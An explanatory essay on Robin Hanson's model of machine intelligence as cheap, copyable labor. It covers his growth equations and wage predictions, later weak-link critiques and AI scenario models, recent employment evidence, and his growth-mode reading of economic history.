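# Robin Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence as cheap, copyable labor

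## How can machine workers speed up growth and still push wages down?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts the effects of advanced artificial intelligence by treating it as a new supply of workers. In his model, machine intelligence means machines that can do human jobs, whether engineers program them, train them or copy them from a human brain. Factories could make these workers as fast as employers wanted to hire them, and at a cost that falls every year, whereas a human worker takes two decades to raise and educate. The rest of the model is standard economics of growth, wages and population. It predicts an economy that doubles in size every year or two while the pay for a given job collapses.

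Hanson's curriculum vitae lists research in machine learning at Lockheed and in statistics at NASA before a doctorate from Caltech. He first presented his approach in a magazine essay in 1994, then developed it into a formal growth model in 1998 and a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an email exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson explained that economic theorists start with the simplest model that captures a situation, usually one with little regulation, and then vary it to see how policies and outside influences would change the outcome. He added that starting with such a model is not a recommendation to leave things unregulated.

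### An old worry about machinery

A worker's marginal product is the extra output an employer gets from one more worker. In a competitive market it sets the wage, because an employer who offered less would lose the worker to a rival and one who offered more would lose money. Machines can raise or lower it. A machine substitutes for workers when it does their job, and complements them when its work makes theirs more valuable. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), which presents a version of the argument without equations, Hanson gives the example of the mass-produced car. It raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands.

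David Ricardo long thought that substitution could not hurt workers as a class, but he changed his mind in a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and then sets half his men to building a machine. His capital is worth as much as before and still brings him £2,000 in profit, but £7,500 of it is now in the machine, leaving only £5,500 for the next year's wages. Ricardo's other case is closer to Hanson's. A farmer takes the food that kept fifty of his hundred laborers and feeds it to horses, which do the same work. Ricardo expected the damage to be limited in practice, because inventions arrive gradually and the savings they make possible pay for new hiring. He also saw a limit on the use of machines, writing that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour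 rises." Nearly the same condition is central to Hanson's model.

In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), Samuelson used a robot example to show that machinery can reduce both wages and output, as Ricardo had claimed. He kept Ricardo's premise that the supply of labor adjusts until wages reach subsistence. Economists call this a Malthusian wage, one that falls to the cost of sustaining a worker because the number of workers grows as fast as the demand for them. Humans have escaped it for a few centuries because output has grown faster than the population.

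Copying would remove that escape. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if engineers could make an upload, a working computer model of a particular person's brain, before they understood intelligence well enough to program it. Take an uploaded contract lawyer who does not mind whether more copies of her exist. An investor offers to lend a new copy the price of its hardware. The copy accepts if its wages, after loan payments, allow a life worth living, and it can start work at once because it already knows contract law. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their pay a little. Investors keep making offers until the wage falls to the lowest that any capable uploaded lawyer will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that lawyer. Hanson told Hughes that his main argument was that uploads would cost much less than people,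 and the story does not require them to be smarter.

### The growth model

The essay described a mechanism but gave no growth rates. On September 30, 1998, Hanson announced a first formal treatment, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on a futurist mailing list. He later revised it as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). The paper has had some influence on later growth theory, though it was never published in a journal and Hanson's own publication list marks it as neither peer reviewed nor edited.

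Its starting point is a textbook production equation with computers added:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads, education and training. The exponents give each input's weight, so if labor's exponent, α, is 0.25, one percent more labor yields a quarter of a percent more output. Ordinary computers complement human workers because a larger M raises the marginal product of L. Machine intelligence enters through the definition of labor, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can replace them one for one. The equation therefore uses separate variables, M and U, for the two effects of machinery that Ricardo had to weigh against each other.

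Nobody builds the U machines until they are profitable. Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest the money could have earned and takes a loss as newer computers get cheaper. If a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35% a year), the owner needs to earn roughly $400 in the first year, $50 for the interest and $350 for the lost value. In general, the computer's marginal product must equal (I + d)P, where P is its price, I the interest rate and d the rate at which prices fall. A machine worker costs as much as any other computer in the model, so it must earn the same amount. While human wages are below that amount, investors buy only ordinary computers, U stays at zero, and wages rise along with output per person, as they have for generations.

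Eventually the falling bar meets the rising wage. Investors then add machine workers until a worker's marginal product equals a computer's, which means that the wage equals (I + d)P. If I and d hold steady, the wage falls with the price of computers, and a human who does the same job has to accept the same pay. The result is the same whether machine workers are free and paying off debt on their hardware or owned by someone who collects their earnings. Hanson made this point on the mailing list the day after the announcement, when a reader asked why he had assumed slavery.

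### From 4.3% to 45% a year

To get from here to a growth rate, turn the production equation into rates of change: output grows as fast as technology, plus the growth of each input times its weight. With a constant interest rate, ordinary capital grows in step with output. The stock of computers grows faster than output, by the rate d, since buyers keep adding machines until the last one earns only its new, lower cost. Write g for the growth of output, a for that of technology and n for that of the human population. As long as humans supply all the labor, a little rearranging gives

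g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machine workers pay, labor expands the way computers do. Human population growth drops out, and labor's weight α joins γ:

g = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson used weights of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumed that the human population grows 1.5% a year, technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The weight on labor is smaller than the two-thirds of income that goes to wages in rich countries because it covers only raw labor, while K includes education and training.

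| | Humans do all the labor | Machine workers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human population growth × weight | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38 | 0 |
| Fall in computer prices × weight | 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.69 | 0.27 × 34.7 = 9.36 |
| Sum | 2.07 | 10.36 |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

Most of the jump comes from the third row. The fall in computer prices used to apply to an input with a weight of 0.02 and now applies to one with a weight of 0.27, which makes the sum five times larger. The divisor also halves, because labor has joined the inputs that expand whenever output does, so every improvement feeds back more strongly. If computer prices stopped falling (d = 0), the first equation would give 2.9% growth and the second 4.3%. In this example, the ability to make workers on demand would by itself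 raise growth by half, and the tenfold speedup depends on workers who keep getting cheaper.

In the same example, wages fall as output grows because labor as a whole still earns the same fraction of output, but that share is divided among many more workers. The number of workers, nearly all of them machines, grows by about 80% a year, which is the sum of the 45% growth in output and the 35% fall in computer prices. After ten years, output would be some 90 times larger and the workforce about 2,900 times larger, so pay per worker would be one thirty-second of what it was. This is a Malthusian wage, set by the cost of hardware instead of food. Hanson noted that it could fall below what a human needs to live on if machines cost less than that.

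Machine workers can push wages down when some other input cannot grow along with them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the natives. If production can scale up in proportion, wages return to their old level once investors have built the matching factories and equipment. If land is in fixed supply, a case they model with Hanson's form of the production equation, wages stagnate even when technology improves human and machine labor equally, and they fall when machines substitute perfectly for people and only the machines improve. The weights on the inputs in Hanson's own model add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. He names no fixed factor, but his equation has diminishing returns as if there were one.

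The crossover comes sooner if the two costs start closer together. In the example, wages rise by 2.8% a year before the crossover, while the earnings a machine needs to break even fall by 35% a year. Even a machine worker that starts out a thousand times too expensive would therefore break even in about 18 years. Trammell and Korinek go further with the same logic. They conclude, crediting Hanson among others, that if a machine that can do all work is possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make it profitable even if its price never falls. With wages rising by 2.8% a year, however, closing a thousandfold gap this way would take around 250 years.

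### What the assumptions do

Hanson assumes that computer prices fall at a steady rate forever, that capital never wears out, that factories make machines instantly and employers can use them immediately, and that investors demand a constant interest rate as long as growth is steady. Human population and technology grow at rates set outside the model. Some of these simplifications are harmless. Wear and tear would raise what each machine has to earn without changing the growth rates. Faster growth would probably raise interest rates, and a rise of 40 percentage points would roughly double the required earnings, and hence the wage, but only once. The wage would then go back to halving every two years. Instant production is a more generous assumption, because the workforce has to grow by 80% a year. Most of the result depends on computer prices falling forever, as the zero-decline case shows.

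Other choices in the model lower the estimate. Doug Bailey, a reader of the first draft, asked why technology in the model did not improve faster when the economy grew faster. Hanson answered that growth models of that kind produce large swings more easily and are less widely accepted, and that he wanted to avoid the accusation that he had "cooked" the speedup. The revised paper includes such a model anyway, as a variation based on learning by doing. Technology improves with cumulative output, and computers get cheaper with the cumulative number in use. Hanson tuned this version to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time, then lowered human labor's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 and shifted the difference to machines. The doubling time fell to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth disappears and the growth rate climbs without limit. This can be read as a sign of how conservative the main model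 is, but it seems at least as much a sign that this version is too sensitive to a guessed parameter, since a change in the third decimal place can decide the outcome.

The main model is sensitive in the same way, but less so. If all three weights rise by a fifth, and technology growth falls enough to keep the starting growth rate unchanged, the doubling time with machine workers drops from 18 months to under 6. The weights then add up to 0.92, so the denominator shrinks to less than 0.08 and small changes in the numerator produce large changes in growth.

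Hanson also considered jobs that only humans can do, since some customers may pay for the status of having a real person serve them. If such work keeps a weight of 0.05, out of labor's original 0.25, the economy doubles every 27 months. Keeping these jobs affects wages far more than growth. Human workers' share of output falls to a fifth of its old level, but their total pay now grows with output, so after the initial drop wages rise by nearly 30% a year and pass their old level in five or six years. The equation favors this scenario because it multiplies inputs together, so a scarce input never caps output. This rules out what later economists call weak links.

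### When machines take over jobs gradually

In Hanson's simplest model, machines go overnight from useless as workers to equally good at every job, which he acknowledged is unnatural. His second model ranks all types of job by how large an advantage humans have over computers. At any moment, humans and computers cost the same at one border job. Computers do every job below the border and humans do every job above it, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper. Each job complements all the others, so when computers take over one job, the jobs people keep become more valuable.

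In 2008 Hanson pictured this as a landscape, with the most human tasks on high ground and a rising sea of tasks that machines do best.

In this model, every type of job earns a fixed share of output, so human workers' combined share depends on how many types they still hold. When automation goes from 10% to 20% of job types, that share shrinks by a ninth, which ordinary growth soon makes up. When it goes from 80% to 90%, the share halves. Wages can therefore rise through a long stretch of automation and drop steeply near the end. At the border between human and machine jobs, employers must also be indifferent between the two kinds of worker. If a human does the border job three times as well as a computer, the human earns three times as much. Wages then fall with computer prices, except to the extent that people move to jobs where their advantage is larger.

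In Hanson's example of how fast this change could happen, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. He assumes that the human advantage over machines is three times as large at the upper point as at the lower one, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. He doesn't give the wage, but it follows from the first two assumptions. Computer prices fall to a quarter of their starting level while the human advantage at the border between human and machine jobs triples, so the wage falls to three-quarters of its starting level. Output per person more than doubles over the same period.

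The result depends heavily on the factor of three, for which the paper offers no evidence. With a factor of a hundred and the other numbers unchanged, the same shift takes about ten years, during which the wage nearly triples. Wages need never fall if the human advantage rises without limit, and fast enough, toward the top of the scale. Hanson expects the advantage to level off across a wide range of tasks instead. He explained in IEEE Spectrum that the cheapest smart machines may be copies of human brains, whose abilities relative to people would be about the same from one task to the next. A technology with more uneven abilities would take over human work more slowly. A third model, which separates hardware from software and treats education as its own kind of capital, doesn't change these conclusions. None of the three models allows for new kinds of jobs.

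### Income without wages

Falling wages reduce income only for people who live on wages. In Hanson's model, people who hold a constant fraction of all capital, including the machines or the loans that paid for them, see their income grow as fast as the economy. In the worked example, this makes the average human almost 80 times richer after ten years, even though hourly pay falls by 97%. People would work less because they would gain little from it.

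Keeping a constant fraction of the capital stock would be hard, though, because the stock would be growing in value by 45% a year. A family that spent all its returns would soon own a trivial part of it, but might still live very well on a fixed sum. A family that started with only its ability to work would have nothing to fall back on. Hanson had seen this problem in 1994, when he advised readers to diversify their assets and suggested that people might sell shares of their future wages in exchange for mutual funds. Hughes replied in the 2007 debate that most people have little confidence they would come out ahead once machines had devalued their labor, and that a basic income would protect more of them than stock ownership. Hanson did not reject redistribution. In the 1994 essay he had already preferred taxing uploads, with the proceeds going to those who lose from the change, to banning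 them. But he pointed out that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the comparatively rich.

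## Do later economics and the evidence support the model?

In Hanson's equations, a large enough supply of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Several economists who have modeled AI since then doubt this. They think production has weak links, which are essential tasks that are hard to automate and therefore limit total output. This is the strongest economic objection to Hanson's growth rates, though it bears more on how long the economy takes to change than on where it ends up.

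### Weak links

The dispute turns largely on one number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another. Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks, writing contracts and building houses. AI makes contracts cheaper and cheaper, while house building stays as it was. Let X₁ be the output of contracts and X₂ the output of houses, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

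Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

With an elasticity of 1, the value in Hanson's continuum of jobs, it is

Y = √(X₁ × X₂)

| Output of contracts | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Builders' share of income | Total output, elasticity 1 | Builders' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.16 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 10 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | Unlimited | 50% |

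With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, free contracts can at most double total output, because the economy still needs houses. If the contract writers all retrained as equally good builders, the ceiling would be four times the original output. With an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling, and a millionfold increase in contracts makes the economy a thousand times richer with no extra houses, which is hard to believe for tasks this different.

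Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought this argument into the economics of AI. They started from William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products get cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to compensate. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." In their model, growth can stay steady and labor can keep a stable share of income even as machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year and the economy approaches full automation.

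This fits the historical record better than an elasticity of 1. In the economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, which has that elasticity, every round of automation raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Yet US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, engines and computers spread. Aghion and colleagues note that growth may also have stayed steady because new human tasks appeared as fast as machines took over old ones.

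Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, provide data for a more direct check. They had ChatGPT list the tasks that US industries have needed over the past century and judge how many of them machines did at each date. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If each task earned an equal and fixed share of output, as job types do in Hanson's continuum, labor's share of income would have fallen by about 70%. It actually fell from 65% to 58%. The estimates are rough, and Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic," but even half as much automation would have implied a fall of more than a third in labor's share.

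Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. If tasks that earn a share s of total income become free, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by around 1%. Unlimited free cognitive labor, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. These results are sensitive to σ. At 0.75, free cognitive labor would more than triple output.

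In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones illustrates the intuition with a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s. Its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because although the computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which one to invert.

### How long the limit lasts

An essential task holds the economy back only until machines can do it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, and growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, and nearly all income goes to labor. Hanson's version with a few human-only jobs still doubled the economy every 27 months because it assumes a different elasticity of substitution.

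Jones and Tonetti dispute how fast growth would rise. They first assume that machines keep improving at tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, their estimate for American business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. The path for the first 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines eventually do every task. The 3.6-point estimate is a minimum, and it depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers about the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum drops to 0.1 points.

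Their second simulation assumes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. In Hanson's example, machine workers get 35% cheaper each year, so the two sides disagree about how fast machine labor improves as well as about the elasticity.

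Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, researchers can't aim their work at the bottlenecks, although the rewards would be enormous, and AI can't improve itself separately from technology in general. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which is close to what Hanson did in 1998. The addition would matter only if digital workers could do the bottleneck tasks, so the result still depends on how soon those tasks are automated. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects that to happen much earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

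### The case for very fast growth, and the case against

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed this debate before most of these papers appeared. They named three sources of explosive growth. First, an AI workforce can expand along with the economy, which brings increasing returns to scale. Second, it can expand very quickly. Third, output jumps if automation that might have taken many decades happens in a short period. The first two are recognizably Hanson's. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled out a tenfold acceleration. They put its probability at about 50% if AI that can do all cognitive work arrives this century.

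Trammell and Korinek conclude from their survey of growth models that sufficiently advanced AI would probably both raise growth and lower labor's share of income. In one model they survey, by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, robots can replace people in making ordinary goods, but people still help to build the robots. Output then has a ceiling, since the supply of robots depends on the supply of people. The ceiling disappears once an extra robot in a robot factory adds more than one robot to the factory's output. In Hanson's model, investors turn output directly into machine workers, without a separate robot-building step.

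Ben Moll and Alex Imas are among the economists who think a growth explosion is possible in theory but very unlikely soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

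Their advice is to think about levels before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6% becomes ten times larger. At Hanson's 45%, it would become more than 800 times larger. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things to hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
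- The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

Hanson's main model doesn't need the last condition, because general technology in it improves by only 1% a year, but it depends heavily on the first two. The second is the weak-link argument applied to consumer spending. If people spend their new wealth on human care, land or anything else that machines can't supply more of, cheap machine output becomes a small part of the economy, as food did.

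### A smaller share of a larger economy

A model from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, shows what could happen to workers in between. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals and office staff, and everyone else. They assume that AI can take over only cognitive tasks and that the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, more than doubles productivity wherever firms use it and creates no new tasks for people.

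| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
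| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls by a quarter, but the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Three-quarters of 1.32 is about 1, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway, and capital owners receive the entire gain. The average wage rises because labor income is split among about 8% fewer workers.

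The average wage equals output per worker times labor's share of output, so wages fall only if that share shrinks faster than output per worker grows. Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case, due to William Nordhaus, in which capital substitutes easily but imperfectly for labor. Wages in that case grow rapidly even as labor's share approaches zero. Wages fall in Hanson's model, where the substitution is perfect.

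Many people lose their jobs in Korinek and colleagues' model because it assumes that cognitive wages adjust slowly. If wages adjusted at once, as they do in Hanson's model, AI would add hardly any unemployment, but cognitive wages would end up 42% below their path without AI and other wages 70% above it. To keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been, the government would have to transfer about 9% of GDP to them, which Korinek and colleagues consider unprecedented. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this too pessimistic over ten years, because much of the adjustment can happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead.

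The average wage can also fall in this model if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns. Automation then makes equipment scarce and expensive, so workers have less of it. When the response is a third as strong as in the main version, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged return, the average wage rises by 30%. In Hanson's model, wages collapse even though capital is just as plentiful, because machines can do every job and returns diminish. In the Anthropic Institute's model, humans still do the physical work through 2030, and that work is the bottleneck that pushes wages up. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

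### What the data show so far

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs of an automation revolution in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Twenty-five ordinary job features explained over half of the variation in automation, and the best single predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. The kinds of job that were more automated stayed the same over those two decades, whereas a takeover by a new kind of technology would be expected to change them. Jobs that became more automated saw no particular change in pay or employment. In May 2025, Hanson wrote in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference.

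Two decades without much disruption are weak evidence for Scholl and Hanson's conclusion that workers "have little to fear if such a revolution does come." In Hanson's own model of gradual automation, wages may fall steeply only near the end of the process.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the mixed results of studies covering the years since chatbots became widespread. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. By August 2026, the same researchers put the gap at 19%, but found no widespread displacement. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but it had little to do with whether their employers had adopted AI. A 2026 study by Davis found that employment in the most exposed American sectors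 has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen.

Computing power has grown much as Hanson assumed. Jones's figure of a 100-million-fold increase since the 1970s implies a doubling about every two years, the pace at which computer prices halve in Hanson's example. The cost of a given piece of machine work can fall faster, because better software lets the same chip do more. AI's effect on economic growth is harder to measure. The IMF points out in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) that GDP figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count the huge spending on equipment, but understate its wider effects on productivity.

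Forecasters expect little change soon. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year by 2030. The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses humans by 2030 at most cognitive and physical tasks, counting only what it can do as cheaply and reliably as people. That is close to the point where Hanson's machine workers become cost-effective. In this scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, with the share of adults in the labor force falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI will progress.

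The figures so far fit the first phase of Hanson's model, in which computers mostly complement workers and wages rise. They can't yet test the second phase, which begins only when machines can do whole jobs for less than a human wage across most of the economy. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI touched tasks worth about 14% of the economy's work, and that firms used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. All three of their scenarios start from these numbers and stay close together until 2027. Even a clear fall in office workers' pay would not show that the second phase had begun, because in their extreme scenario that pay falls while the average wage rises. In Hanson's second phase, wages would fall in most occupations at once, including physical ones, while growth sped up.

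## Does the history of growth point to a sudden jump?

The second phase of Hanson's growth model has no precedent in recent data, so he looked for one in the distant past. In 1998, the year he drafted the model, he also began a statistical history of the world economy, which led him to forecast growth even faster than 45% a year. Ten years later he defended this kind of evidence against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought it irrelevant to what an AI could do once it began to improve itself.

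### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson (1998, revised until 2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of world output into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. Most of his 54 data points came from the economic historian Brad De Long. For most of history, De Long inferred output from population size and growth, since people lived close to subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population estimates: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. These imply a doubling time of about 221,000 years, almost exactly his model's estimate for the whole hunting era.

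He joined each mode to the next with the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the contribution of the old mode and y that of the new one, each growing at its own rate. When a is 1, the two simply add up. A large a makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and an a close to zero stretches the switch over a very long time. The best fit has an a of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land and labor, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return.

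| Growth mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

The first row measures the size of the largest animal brains. Hanson included it because a human economy could not begin until brains reached human size. Since this row does not describe an economy, the table shows only two transitions between economies.

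### A forecast from three ratios

If the next speedup resembles the earlier ones, the new doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by 140, 150 or 250, which is between 1 and 2.5 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The precision is hard to take seriously because it rests on the agreement of three ratios, one of which involves brain growth.

The forecast also depends on a choice between two curves that fit the data almost equally well. Hanson's preferred formula misses the data by 1.7% on average, and a plain sum of four exponentials misses by 1.8%. The plain sum gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and needs an extra growth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and industry. With this curve, the same extrapolation gives the next mode a doubling time between 18 days and four years.

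The date of the next transition is even harder to estimate. Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies the economy by a similar factor before the next one takes over. Using the factors for hunting and farming, he found that industry should have given way in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Using the factor for brain growth, he found that it would last until 2072. A different way of counting the growth in each mode gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

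Hanson's forecast changed considerably between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 post to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. According to the 2001 growth paper, the 1998 version had a median prediction of one to two years, starting around 2025. Announcing a revision in March 2000 in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) wrote that he now "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. The May 2000 version put the doubling time in weeks, and by December Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one measured in days. Later, in *The Great Cycle Rule* on Overcoming Bias, he rounded industry's doubling time to fifteen years, which puts the next era's doubling time at about a month.

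### How the forecasts have done

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). That is three times as long as the 6.3-year industrial doubling time in Hanson's model. Hanson had an explanation for part of the gap. Output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he argued that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition from farming. But his formula implies that growth should have been rising over those two decades and averaged a little over 5% a year, enough to double output in 13 years. It averaged under 4%. Even if the formula were right, the economy would need about two more centuries to get close to the industrial growth rate in his model. His forecast of a doubling time in weeks therefore starts from a rate that the world economy has never reached.

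Hanson had run his own test, fitting the curves only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. The years since 2000 make the estimated growth rate look doubtful too.

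The median date of 2025 has passed, and nothing like the growth of 41% to 100% a year implied by a doubling time of one to two years has begun. This doesn't refute the projection, since a median leaves even odds of a later date and Hanson warned that the uncertainties were large. But it does weaken the projection as a reason not to dismiss his 45% growth rate, which is how he had used it. He also mentioned that cheap computers were due to match the power of a human brain around 2025. People who expected machine intelligence to follow from hardware favored that date, and the hardware forecast has held up better than the one about growth.

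### One long acceleration

The same history can be read as a single acceleration with bumps in it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed an equation in which growth depends on size:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is population or output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and y reaches infinity in a finite time. Their curve for world population reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has slowed to about 1% a year.

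Roodman fitted a version of this equation to world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks with lasting effects, so that an epidemic can delay an invention and everything that depends on it. His estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next would take 13, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings would be complete within about 41 years. In the full model, the median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. When he lets production use up natural resources, output shoots up and then falls to zero.

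Roodman acknowledges his model's failures. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicts, and since 1960 growth has fallen increasingly below its predictions. Fitting the model to world population instead of output moves the median explosion date to 2175, and fitting it to income per person makes the typical simulated history explode by 6600 BC.

Hanson had also tried a curve of this kind. It missed his data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. His own formula fit more closely, but that is unsurprising because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three.

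The ancient data may be too poor to settle the question. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas supplied much of De Long's series, put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 610 million in 1700. If the population had grown as fast before the year 1 as it did afterward, it would have increased 1,800-fold over those ten thousand years. On their figures it increased only about 40-fold, so growth must have accelerated well before industrialization. But the United Nations has used 300 million for the year 1. With that one change, steady growth would mean a 65-fold increase before the year 1, close to the 75-fold increase in the estimates, so the figures no longer show an acceleration.

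Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), concluded that the case for continuous acceleration gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than its supporters suppose. He finds it plausible that the industrial revolution was a change of phase, which is closer to Hanson's view. But a commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a forecasting post that builds on the growth modes, points out that even if the modes are real, they give "extremely sparse information" about the time between transitions. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, and another asked whether the estimates of ancient output had been made by assuming exponential growth in the first place.

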